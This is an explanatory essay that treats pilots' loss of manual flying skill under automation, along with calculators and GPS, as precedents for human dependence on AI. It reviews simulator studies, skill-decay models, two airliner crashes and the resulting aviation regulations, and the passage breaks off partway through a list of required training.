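# Autopilots, GPS and calculators as precedents for dependence on AI

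## What a dependence ratchet is, and how to recognise one

Over the past century, people have handed over to machines several skills that once took long practice. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading and can fly most of an airliner's route. A satellite navigation device works out its position from the signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS) or a similar set of satellites and gives spoken directions. A pocket calculator does the arithmetic that schools used to drill. These devices save effort and usually make fewer mistakes than people do, but all of them have raised the worry that people would lose the skill, or never learn it, and then be unable to do without the machine. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have revived that worry for writing, programming and reasoning.

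The worry about dependence combines several claims that can be true or false separately. A person can rely on a machine for life without being harmed by it. Dependence is troubling when relying on the machine makes it steadily harder to stop. This is called a dependence ratchet, after the toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way.

### The terms

*Offloading* means giving a mental or manual task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Someone who saves a friend's number in a phone instead of learning it has offloaded some remembering. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review of the psychology by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, gives arithmetic on a calculator and wayfinding by GPS as examples. *Unaided skill* is how well a person does the task without the tool. For phone numbers, it is how many friends a person could ring from a borrowed phone. Unaided skill can't be judged from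 how well the same person does with the tool.

*Skill decay* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An adult who wrote fluent longhand at school and has typed ever since may find handwriting slow and tiring. *Non-acquisition* means never learning the skill because the tool was there from the start. Someone who learned to drive in an automatic car may be unable to use a clutch because they never learned how.

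Decay and non-acquisition can produce the same score on the same test, but they need different evidence. Decay shows up when a person does worse than before. For that reason *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, ranks it as the most visible of the harms it discusses, and in principle the simplest to treat: bring back the practice. Non-acquisition leaves no earlier score to compare with, so a researcher has to find a second group who learned without the tool. (Both terms concern learned skills. Basic abilities such as working memory may be sturdier, as Cash and colleagues point out.)

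*Dependence* on a tool means that losing it causes a marked drop in performance. A shop depends on its till if nobody on the staff can total a basket on paper when the till breaks. Much dependence is harmless. A short-sighted reader depends on her glasses, but wearing them does not weaken her eyes.

In a *dependence ratchet*, using a tool lowers people's unaided skill or removes the *fallback*, which is the people, training and equipment that can do the task when the tool fails. Either loss leads people to use the tool more and makes it harder to go back to working without it. For example, a man moves abroad after a year of evening classes and speaks the language a little worse each month because he lets a translation app speak it for him.

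Dependence can also stop short of a ratchet. It has *stabilised* if it has stopped deepening without anyone acting against it. It is *countered* if rules, training or preserved equipment hold it back. The two may look alike on a graph, but a countered dependence can start to deepen again when those measures lapse.

### How the loop runs

The man with the translation app begins by using it for hard conversations, at the bank or the doctor's, so he no longer practises them himself. After some months he is slower and makes more mistakes without the app. It now compares better with his own efforts, though nobody has improved it, so he starts using it for easy conversations too. That leaves him with even less practice, so his unaided skill falls further and he uses the app more.

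Any of these links can break. Using the app may not cut his practice if he tries each sentence himself before checking it. Less practice may not lower his skill much if he learned the language thoroughly to begin with. Lower skill may not raise his use of the app, either because he is embarrassed enough to go back to evening classes or because he already uses the app for everything. Without the link from lower skill to more use, ordinary forgetting lowers his skill to some level, where it stays.

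Organisations have their own form of the loop. When the tool works well, managers cut the hours of training in the old method, scrap the old equipment because it costs money to keep idle, and don't replace the teachers who retire. Eventually the organisation can no longer work without the tool, and this becomes a reason to buy a better one. This can happen without any employee forgetting the old method. The cycle can even start before the tool arrives, because the expectation of automation discourages investment in human skill and so makes automation more likely. This is one reason *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives for treating self-reinforcing reliance on AI as a concern for whole societies.

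### Four questions to put to every case

1. Does unaided skill fall?
2. Does lower skill raise use?
3. Can people reverse the loss, and at what cost?
4. Does a fallback survive?

There is good general evidence that skills decline with disuse. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use, a very large drop. From a fit to those data, he estimates that cognitive skills reach half their eventual loss in about 48 days and physical skills in about 106. But these figures are for people who stopped altogether. Most users of a tool still do some of the task themselves, so studies of each tool are needed to measure how much their skills decline.

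A loss of skill may be acceptable if the work improves. It becomes a ratchet only if the less skilled user then relies on the tool more often, so researchers have to track use as well as skill to recognise one. How much a ratchet matters depends on how hard it is to reverse. A refresher course of a few weeks is a nuisance, but a ten-year gap in the supply of teachers is much more serious. If the tool fails, the consequences depend on whether a fallback still exists.

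The answers can differ for a person, a generation and an institution. A workshop might have forty machinists who all learned on hand-operated lathes. The owner buys computer-controlled ones, two machinists retire each year, and their replacements learn only the new machines. Even if every older machinist keeps the skill until retirement, after twenty years nobody there can turn a part by hand. The institution may lose the ability much sooner. If the owner sells the last hand lathe after eight years, the twenty-four skilled machinists who remain can neither use the skill nor pass it on. The reverse also happens. Most of the staff forget a procedure, but the institution keeps it as a fallback because one small team practises it every quarter.

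Loss across a generation is also harder to notice. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of junior staff in product development who lose the work that builds judgement. Nobody sees the gap until a new kind of problem requires that judgement.

Averages can also hide how well people could manage without AI. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) simulated workers who choose between AI and their own skill. Populations with nearly the same average skill, about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, could be made up entirely of middling workers or of experts and people who could do almost nothing alone. The divided population is less fair, but it would cope better if the AI failed, provided that people could reach the experts.

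### A small model with two resting points

A few lines of arithmetic make the loop concrete. Every number in this model is an invention, there only to keep the sums short.

Let s be a user's unaided skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (expert), and let h be the share of tasks the user does by hand. Each month:

new s = s + 0.2h(1 − s) − 0.1(1 − h)s

The term with 0.2 is the skill gained through practice, which grows with the share of tasks done by hand and with how much the user has left to learn. The term with 0.1 is the skill lost through disuse, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill the user has to lose. Skill also determines the user's habits, which creates a feedback loop. A user with s above 0.5 does 90% of tasks by hand; otherwise the user does 10%.

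Skill stops changing when gain equals loss, at s = 2h/(1 + h). This gives a skill of about 0.95 when h is 0.9 and about 0.18 when h is 0.1. Each skill level is consistent with the habits that produce it, so a user at either level stays there. The same tool and rules of learning can therefore produce either a skilled user or a dependent one.

Suppose the skilled user delegates everything for a while, perhaps during a busy season. Skill shrinks by a tenth each month, to 0.85, 0.77, 0.69, 0.62, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.45. A user who stops delegating everything after six months, with skill at 0.503, returns to the old habits and climbs back to 0.95. After seven months skill is 0.453, which is below the line, so the user does only a tenth of the work by hand and drifts down to 0.18, even though the tool has not changed.

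Compulsory practice can bring the user back, but only if there is enough of it. Skill settles at 2h/(1 + h), which exceeds 0.5 only when h is greater than one third.

| Share of tasks a rule reserves for hand work | Where skill settles under the rule | Months to climb from 0.18 to above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | never |
| 40% | 0.57 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 7 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 3 |

A rule requiring 30% raises skill from 0.18 to 0.46, and an evaluator could fairly report an improvement, but the user slides back once the rule lapses. Returning takes months of worse or slower work, which someone has to be willing to accept.

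It also follows from the same equation that a beginner can fail to acquire the skill at all. A beginner who starts at 0 with the tool available never gets above 0.18. Four months of unassisted work first would take the beginner to 0.59, and ordinary habits would then build the rest of the skill. Krakauer reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model of a single user. In it, someone who never learned the skill collapses into dependence once the tool is available about 38% of the time, while a well-trained person does so only at about 87%. He concludes that people should learn arithmetic before using a calculator.

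The two resting points come from the rule of habit. If everyone does half the tasks by hand whatever their skill, all users end up at a single resting point, 0.67. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove more generally that skill has a single stable level when the share of work delegated is fixed, and that two appear only when reliance responds to how well the person and the AI perform. So a rule that fixes the manual share can break the loop even where it does not keep skill high. They also find that a more capable AI enlarges the range of starting points from which people slide into dependence. The small model behaves the same way if a better tool makes users less inclined to trust themselves. With the line moved from 0.5 to 0.9, a single month of full delegation is enough to push the expert into dependence.

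The small model is based on an optimistic assumption about recovery, that a user with no skill learns fastest. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume nearly the opposite. Their analogy is the bacterium *Buchnera*, whose genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its host took over the functions of the missing genes. In their equations learning requires existing skill, so a person at zero regains it at a hundredth of the rate that would otherwise apply, and dependence is close to permanent. Their data cannot show which assumption is right, because they fitted each field's forgetting rate to a single measured decline. There is also reason to expect easier recovery in people who once had the skill. Krakauer draws on a theory of memory in which a skill can become hard to retrieve while much of it remains stored, in which case renewed practice would bring it back early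 on. This does not apply to people who never learned the skill, because they have nothing stored to retrieve.

The results change again when people copy one another. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates workers who imitate higher-earning peers. Unaided expert work pays 1, and the payoff of AI-assisted work rises from 0.6 to 1.2 for a time before returning to 0.6. When the rise lasted 15 time units (one unit is the average gap between a worker's decisions about using AI), none of the simulated populations stayed dependent. At 16 units 30% did, and at 17 all did. The speed of relearning determined whether a population could return to unaided work at all, and the speed of forgetting determined how easily it became dependent. In the small model both speeds set the compulsory share, because the user keeps delegating part of the work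 while relearning. Workers who return to unaided work in Lambiotte's simulations delegate nothing, so this effect is absent there.

Skill loss does not guarantee a ratchet. Frigerio and colleagues include an opposing effect. AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work, which pushes some of them back to their own skill. Two stable states appear only when lost skill increases dependence more than this effect reduces it. The effect is plausible for essays and designs, but it can hardly apply to sums, since a correct total is worth the same however many people own calculators.

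None of these models establishes that a real dependence ratchet exists. Neither Lambiotte nor Huang and Vishnoi calibrated their models to data. Krakauer graded the published evidence for each part of his model. He rates it as strong for the claims that skills decay through disuse and that offloading on one task increases offloading on the next, but as moderate and indirect for the claim that two lasting states exist under the same conditions. He also notes that no study has measured all the quantities together in one system. The direct test would be to make a tool more available to a group until their unaided skill drops, then make it scarcer and see whether skill returns at the same level of availability. If skill returns only when the tool is much scarcer than that, that would be a dependence ratchet.

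### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation wears away a skill it will one day rely on is much older than these models. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

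Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. These physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When an operator has to take over, something has probably failed and the situation is unusual, so the operator needs to be more skilled and have a lighter workload than average.

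Mental skills are no easier to maintain. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, and classroom theory does not stick without such practice. They also need an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing, and manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Someone who has to answer an alarm starts without that understanding. Monitoring does not solve this, because even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

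Bainbridge also saw that skills can be lost between generations, not only by individuals. The people who monitored automated systems in her day were former manual operators, and she reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

She directly addresses two of the four questions, arguing that unaided skill falls and that the fallback weakens. She does not claim that lower skill raises use, and her one anecdote on that point suggests the opposite. At an automated plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless the management was present, because they valued the skill and the standing that went with it. Lower skill would raise use in such a plant only if the managers or designers responded to a fumbled takeover by automating more. That reaction is plausible, but she does not document it.

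Writers on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) have adopted the argument almost unchanged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites Bainbridge and adds that users may never develop the skills they would need to step in. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes workers who are still accountable for the outcome but no longer do the routine work that would have prepared them for a critical failure.

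Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. She thought a primitive simulator would be enough for learning a plant's basic behaviour, but that learning to react quickly and accurately required a realistic and therefore expensive one. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, even though they rarely need a human to intervene.

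## Manual flying skill among airline pilots: what has been measured

Airline pilots do much the same job as the operators Bainbridge described. They are easier to study than most workers because a full flight simulator reproduces the cockpit, records the pilot's control movements and lets an experimenter switch off one aid at a time.

### What each system takes over

The *autopilot* steers by moving the aircraft's control surfaces. The *autothrottle* adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. The *flight director* works out which control movements the planned path requires and displays them as cues that the pilot can follow by hand, but it does not steer the aircraft itself. The *flight management computer* handles navigation. Pilots enter the whole route before departure, and the computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint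 to the next.

Pilots can switch these systems off separately, so there are degrees of manual flying. A pilot who steers by following the flight director still relies on a computer to calculate how much to steer. With the flight director off as well, the pilot flies on *raw data*, working out the correction from the height, speed, heading and distance off the path shown on the instruments.

Most of the tests use an instrument landing system. Two radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway, the *localizer* for left and right and the *glide slope* for height. Pointers on a scale marked in dots show how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam. A pilot who cannot see the runway at a set minimum height flies a *missed approach*, which means adding power, climbing away and following a published route.

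### Four months without flying

Research on how pilots forget is older than the modern automated cockpit. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, had them stop flying, and tested them four months later. Their hand-eye skill (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) had held up surprisingly well, but their procedural skill had fallen significantly. They were worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was, and recognising that something was abnormal.

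Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) started from this split in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*. They noted that airline pilots differ from people who have stopped flying. Many airlines let pilots switch the aids off now and then, and crews are supposed to check the automation as it works. For example, when the flight management computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the pilots should make their own rough estimate. Pilots might keep their cognitive skills if they follow along like this, and lose them if they stop paying attention once the computer is set.

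### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues recruited 16 paid volunteers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. Seven were captains and nine were first officers (the second in command). They had flown 17,844 hours on average, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew for about five hours in a simulator at NASA, into an airport most had never used. A working 747 pilot in the other seat carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

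To test control skill, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route at three levels of automation. In the autoflight condition, the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle were all on. In the middle condition, the pilots steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on. In the raw-data condition, they moved the controls and thrust levers by hand, without the flight director. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when a course pointer reached the end of its scale.

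| Phase and error | Autoflight | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach, off localizer | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Approach, off glide slope | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
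| Approach, speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Approach, altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach, off course | not flown | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Missed approach, speed | not flown | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Missed approach, altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Only the difference in speed errors during the missed approach was statistically significant. Casner and colleagues write that pilots did worse there with the flight director, but their table shows the opposite, which also fits their explanation that this fast-moving phase overwhelmed the pilots. They concluded that control skill was largely intact, if rusty. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly on raw data early in their careers, but only two said they still practised it even sometimes.

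With so few pilots, a lack of significant differences is weak evidence that there were none. On the arrival, altitude errors were five times as common when pilots flew by hand as when they used autoflight, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons, a skill none of the 16 still practised. Nearly all still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of what came next. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Four did not set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, three went below the minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no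 error of this kind.

The researchers then introduced three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. Almost everyone remarked that something was wrong, but fewer followed it up:

- When one altimeter gave a false reading, 11 of the 16 checked it against the others in the cockpit. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked.
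- When a heading indicator was wrong, 10 checked it and six strayed from their heading. Nine worked out what the fault was.
- When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, which meant that the aircraft was close to losing lift. At the first warning 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

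Seven pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

While the pilots flew, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20.0% of the answers on autoflight, 11.7% when pilots steered by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% on raw data. Mind-wandering had no significant link with control errors. But pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors in the navigation test (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76).

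Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on gradually lose the cognitive skills. This may be right, but the correlations could have other causes. Some pilots may always have been weaker navigators and so found the computer's work harder to follow. Others may be prone to distraction, which would hurt their performance on the test without any loss of skill.

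### Recent practice and fine control

Other researchers have studied control skill more closely and found it less robust. They mainly compare pilots who have recently done a lot of hand flying with pilots who have done little.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots of a short-haul airline in a Boeing 737 simulator, straight after a routine licence check. They flew an approach in cloud with a crosswind and then a missed approach, all on one engine and without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. An examiner judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22% were tolerable but weak. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and agreed almost perfectly with the first. Of the pilots, 77% said that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their own skill worse.

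He also found that total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. After he allowed for total hours, the number of manual approaches pilots had flown in the past month predicted their performance better than the hours they had flown earlier in their careers on older, less automated aircraft. He concluded that a strong background in hand flying may not protect a pilot who has not practised lately.

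The statistics support a narrower version of this. Ebbatson checked more than seventy measures of performance, so chance alone would make three or four look significant. He reports twelve links with recent practice and six with career experience, but he evidently used a one-sided test for recent practice, which looks only for a link in the expected direction, and the stricter two-sided test for career experience. A correlation of −0.344 with recent practice has a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a link this strong) of 0.010, while an almost identical correlation of −0.342 with career experience has a p-value of 0.022. With the two-sided test throughout, five of the links with recent practice remain significant, along with all six for career experience.

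Pilots with more recent manual approaches held a steadier airspeed on the way down (a correlation of −0.44). Of the surviving links, this one matters most for safety, because poor speed control is common in accidents that investigators attribute to manual handling. Career experience affected how smoothly pilots moved the controls, but it was not significantly linked to how accurately the aircraft held its path or speed.

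Ebbatson suggested repeating the test with long-haul pilots, who make few landings. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared short-haul and long-haul pilots, using 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline's rostering department chose them at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340.

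| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Pilots flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, with the autopilot and flight director out of action. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters more than total hours or time since flight school. Including both captains and first officers strengthens this conclusion, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first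 officers and further from their training, so age alone does not easily explain the difference between the fleets.

*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, shows the size of the gap. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach, the typical localizer error was 0.12 to 0.15 dots for short-haul pilots, depending on their style of flying, and 0.24 to 0.28 for long-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots' glide slope errors were also about twice as large. They moved the control stick more and pushed it in two directions at once more often, which instructors discourage on these aircraft.

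However, the A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and lands faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, so the researchers think pilots can fly both with similar precision. But they concede they cannot tell whether the difference in stick movements comes from lack of practice or from the aircraft.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) reported on 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers who had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers deviated by more than one dot, the most a licence test allows. This is probably not independent confirmation, since the same team worked with a European airline on both projects and some pilots may appear in both. The study also compares the oldest group with the youngest, so the effects of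 age and practice are hard to separate.

### Why the results seem to clash

Casner and colleagues found control skill mostly intact, but Ebbatson and the Haslbeck team found that it had declined. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured it. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the pointer reached the end of its scale, while the Haslbeck team recorded errors in fractions of a dot. A long-haul pilot whose error is twice that of a short-haul colleague, but who is only a quarter of a dot off the beam, would have a perfect score on Casner's measure.

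The studies also made different comparisons. Casner and colleagues tested the same pilots with the aids on and off, so they could see whether the pilots still flew acceptably by hand. They had no comparison group with more recent practice. A pilot's control can be good enough for almost every flight and still be worse than it would be with regular practice.

Control skill and cognitive skill are also hard to separate. Ebbatson interviewed expert pilots, who described predicting how the aircraft would respond and acting early. A large aircraft responds slowly, so a pilot who waits for the speed to drift before moving the thrust levers is already late. This may be why speed control was the part of flying most closely tied to recent practice. Some of the apparent loss of control skill could be a loss of anticipation. If so, the studies agree more than they first appear to, because both would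 show a weakness in cognitive skill. Ebbatson allows for this possibility, but he did not measure cognitive skill separately.

### What a single test cannot show

None of these studies followed the same pilots from before they flew automated aircraft. Casner, Ebbatson and the Haslbeck team each tested people once and inferred a decline from the results. Mengelkoch and colleagues tested the same people twice, but those pilots had stopped flying rather than flown with an autopilot.

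In 1995 Veillette compared pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots used to conventional ones. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots used to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal path. But the two groups were different people with different careers. Ebbatson proposed testing the same pilots repeatedly as they moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones, which would separate skill decay from differences that were there at the start.

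Recent work has sometimes overstated what these single tests found. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reviews the literature and proposes a training programme, but tests no pilots. To set how often pilots should practise, Leonidov uses a formula in which skill shrinks by a fixed proportion each month. He bases the rate on a decline of about 30% over four months without practice, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. They measured no such decline, and the pilots they tested were all still flying. The four-month interval comes from Mengelkoch's experiment.

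At Leonidov's rate, a pilot would fall below the minimum standard, 80% of the original skill, after about two and a half months. Park and colleagues, in the model described earlier, use a forgetting rate for pilots of 0.002 a month. The same loss would take more than nine years at that rate in Leonidov's formula, though the comparison is rough because their model has other terms. They obtained this rate by treating a report that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as if the pilots had lost 38% of their ability. The share of pilots who fail a test does not measure how much any of them has forgotten, and without earlier scores it does not show that they have forgotten anything.

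The same few experiments are also used to support claims well beyond aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, describes aviation as the "best-established template" for the loss of skill to AI, and it cites Casner and colleagues for the split between control skills and cognitive skills. The split is plausible and matches what Mengelkoch found by a different method, but the modern evidence for it comes largely from 16 volunteers, with no comparison group.

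### Pilots returning after the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic grounded many airline pilots at once, creating a large, unplanned version of Mengelkoch's experiment. Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a database of safety reports for incidents that involved a lack of proficiency. Fortune (2021) reported that she found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the eight months after. All of them involved landings. One pilot who had approached the runway too high wrote, "I wasn't at the comfort level I would have liked."

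The rise is suggestive, but eleven is a small number of reports. Pilots who had read about rusty skills may also have become more willing to report a poor landing and to blame it on lack of practice.

*The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* reports a survey of 234 pilots whom the pandemic had grounded. The pilots recovered their manual flying skill quickly once they returned, although they had expected it to suffer most. Other kinds of proficiency took significantly longer to come back. This fits the older finding that hand-eye skill lasts longer than procedural skill, and it suggests that pilots who are out of practice can regain control skill fairly easily. However, a questionnaire is a weak measure because pilots do not always judge their own skill well.

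### Does skill fall, and does lower skill raise use?

The evidence suggests, with qualifications, that unaided skill falls. Pilots with little recent hand flying control the aircraft less precisely, and pilots who rely on the flight management computer make serious errors without it. The loss looks like skill decay, since the pilots in these studies had all learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on control skill depends on pilots having learned this way. If airlines cut back early training in basic handling, the problem among new pilots would be that they never acquired the skill.

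It is also unclear whether skill keeps falling or settles at a lower level. Ebbatson's pilots had flown an average of three manual approaches in their 25 flights over the past month. That much practice might hold skill steady below its peak. Finding out would again require testing the same people more than once.

The evidence on whether pilots use automation more as their skill declines is much weaker. The best of it comes from Ebbatson's interviews, in which many pilots described manual flying as a "catch 22": switching the automation off increased their workload and the risk of straying outside the limits, while leaving it on let their skill decay. A pilot who feels this way has a reason to hand-fly less as the skill weakens, which is the link that a dependence ratchet needs. But Ebbatson did not measure whether weaker pilots went on to use the automation more. The correlation between recent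 practice and good flying is consistent with that link, but equally consistent with practice simply improving skill.

Some evidence points the other way. In the NASA study, 11 of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, so concern about decay can also lead to more practice. Other pilots may not notice the decline. Gillen (2008) had 30 US airline pilots fly a set of manoeuvres without a briefing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they averaged about seven years in the same aircraft and seat. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report that the pilots overrated their skills and performed below the standard for certification. A pilot who overrates his own flying has no reason to rely more on the autopilot or to practise.

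Pilots only partly control how much they fly by hand, because schedules, weather, seniority and company rules also affect it. Dependence on automation could therefore keep growing across an airline even if individual pilots resist it. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar warn that an airline that responds to weak manual flying by restricting it will make its crews increasingly dependent on the automation never failing.

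## What aviation regulators did about manual flying

Regulators have pressed airlines to give pilots more hand flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees US airlines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does similar work in Europe alongside national authorities. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for its member states. Whether regulators have countered pilots' dependence on automation depends on how much of what they ask is mandatory and whether it has changed how pilots fly.

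### Two crashes

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected because they no longer had a reliable speed reading. The captain was taking his scheduled rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Correct speed readings came back within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft fell for roughly three and a half minutes, and all 228 people aboard died.

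France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. It had already urged EASA to require regular practice in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude.

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, crashed while landing at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. Construction work had put the airport's glide slope beam out of service, so the pilots had to judge their own descent. The captain flying the aircraft was still training on the 777, and he was too high. He selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This left the autothrottle on but no longer controlling the speed, and he did not realise it. The speed fell to 103 knots,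 34 below the target, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three of the 307 people aboard.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the crew of Asiana Flight 214 had mismanaged the descent, failed to watch the speed and abandoned the approach too late. It also found that the airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage hand flying on passenger flights. The board judged that more practice flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped the captain notice the falling speed and add power, and it recommended that the airline allow more manual flying.

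Neither crash is a clean example of skill decay. The Air France co-pilots had never learned to hand-fly at cruising altitude, so they lacked the skill rather than having lost it. They had little chance to learn it at work, because aircraft between 29,000 and 41,000 feet fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically and crews normally let the autopilot hold the height. The Asiana captain misunderstood what the automation was doing, and the safety board listed the complexity of the 777's systems and Boeing's description of them among the contributing causes. Either better hand flying or better training in the automation might have saved both aircraft.

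### The warnings of 1996 and 2013

The worry predated both crashes. In 1994 the crew of a China Airlines Airbus struggled against the autopilot on the approach to Nagoya in Japan, and 264 people died. An FAA team on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, reviewed the design of modern cockpits and reported in 1996. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) summarises the team's findings as weaknesses in how crews managed the automation and kept track of their situation. These weaknesses are closer to the Asiana captain's mistake than to clumsy handling of the controls.

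Hand flying itself became a main concern in 2013. That January the FAA sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to promote manual flying when conditions suited it. EASA followed in April with a bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), which warned that continuous use of automation could erode pilots' ability to cope without it. The bulletin cited the FAA's alert as a similar recommendation. Air France 447 was part of the background to both warnings, which came before the Asiana 214 crash.

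In September of that year the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of regulators, airlines and researchers updating the 1996 report, delivered *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The first recommendation was for standards and guidance on keeping up manual flying skills. The group wanted pilots to have opportunities to practise, training and checks to cover manual flying directly, and airline policies to support both. Airline policy matters because a pilot who has practised hand flying in a simulator can still work for an airline that discourages it on every flight.

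### What the law requires

The strongest measure came from the US Congress. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls. The next year Congress passed a law requiring airlines to train pilots to recognise and recover from stalls and upsets (when an aircraft unintentionally pitches or banks far outside its normal range). The FAA issued the detailed rule in November 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply.

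Under this rule airline pilots practise six kinds of hand flying in a full flight simulator, as the United States and three other countries described them in the ICAO working paper *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* (2019):

- flying departures and arrivals by hand
- flying slowly
- recovering from a bounced landing
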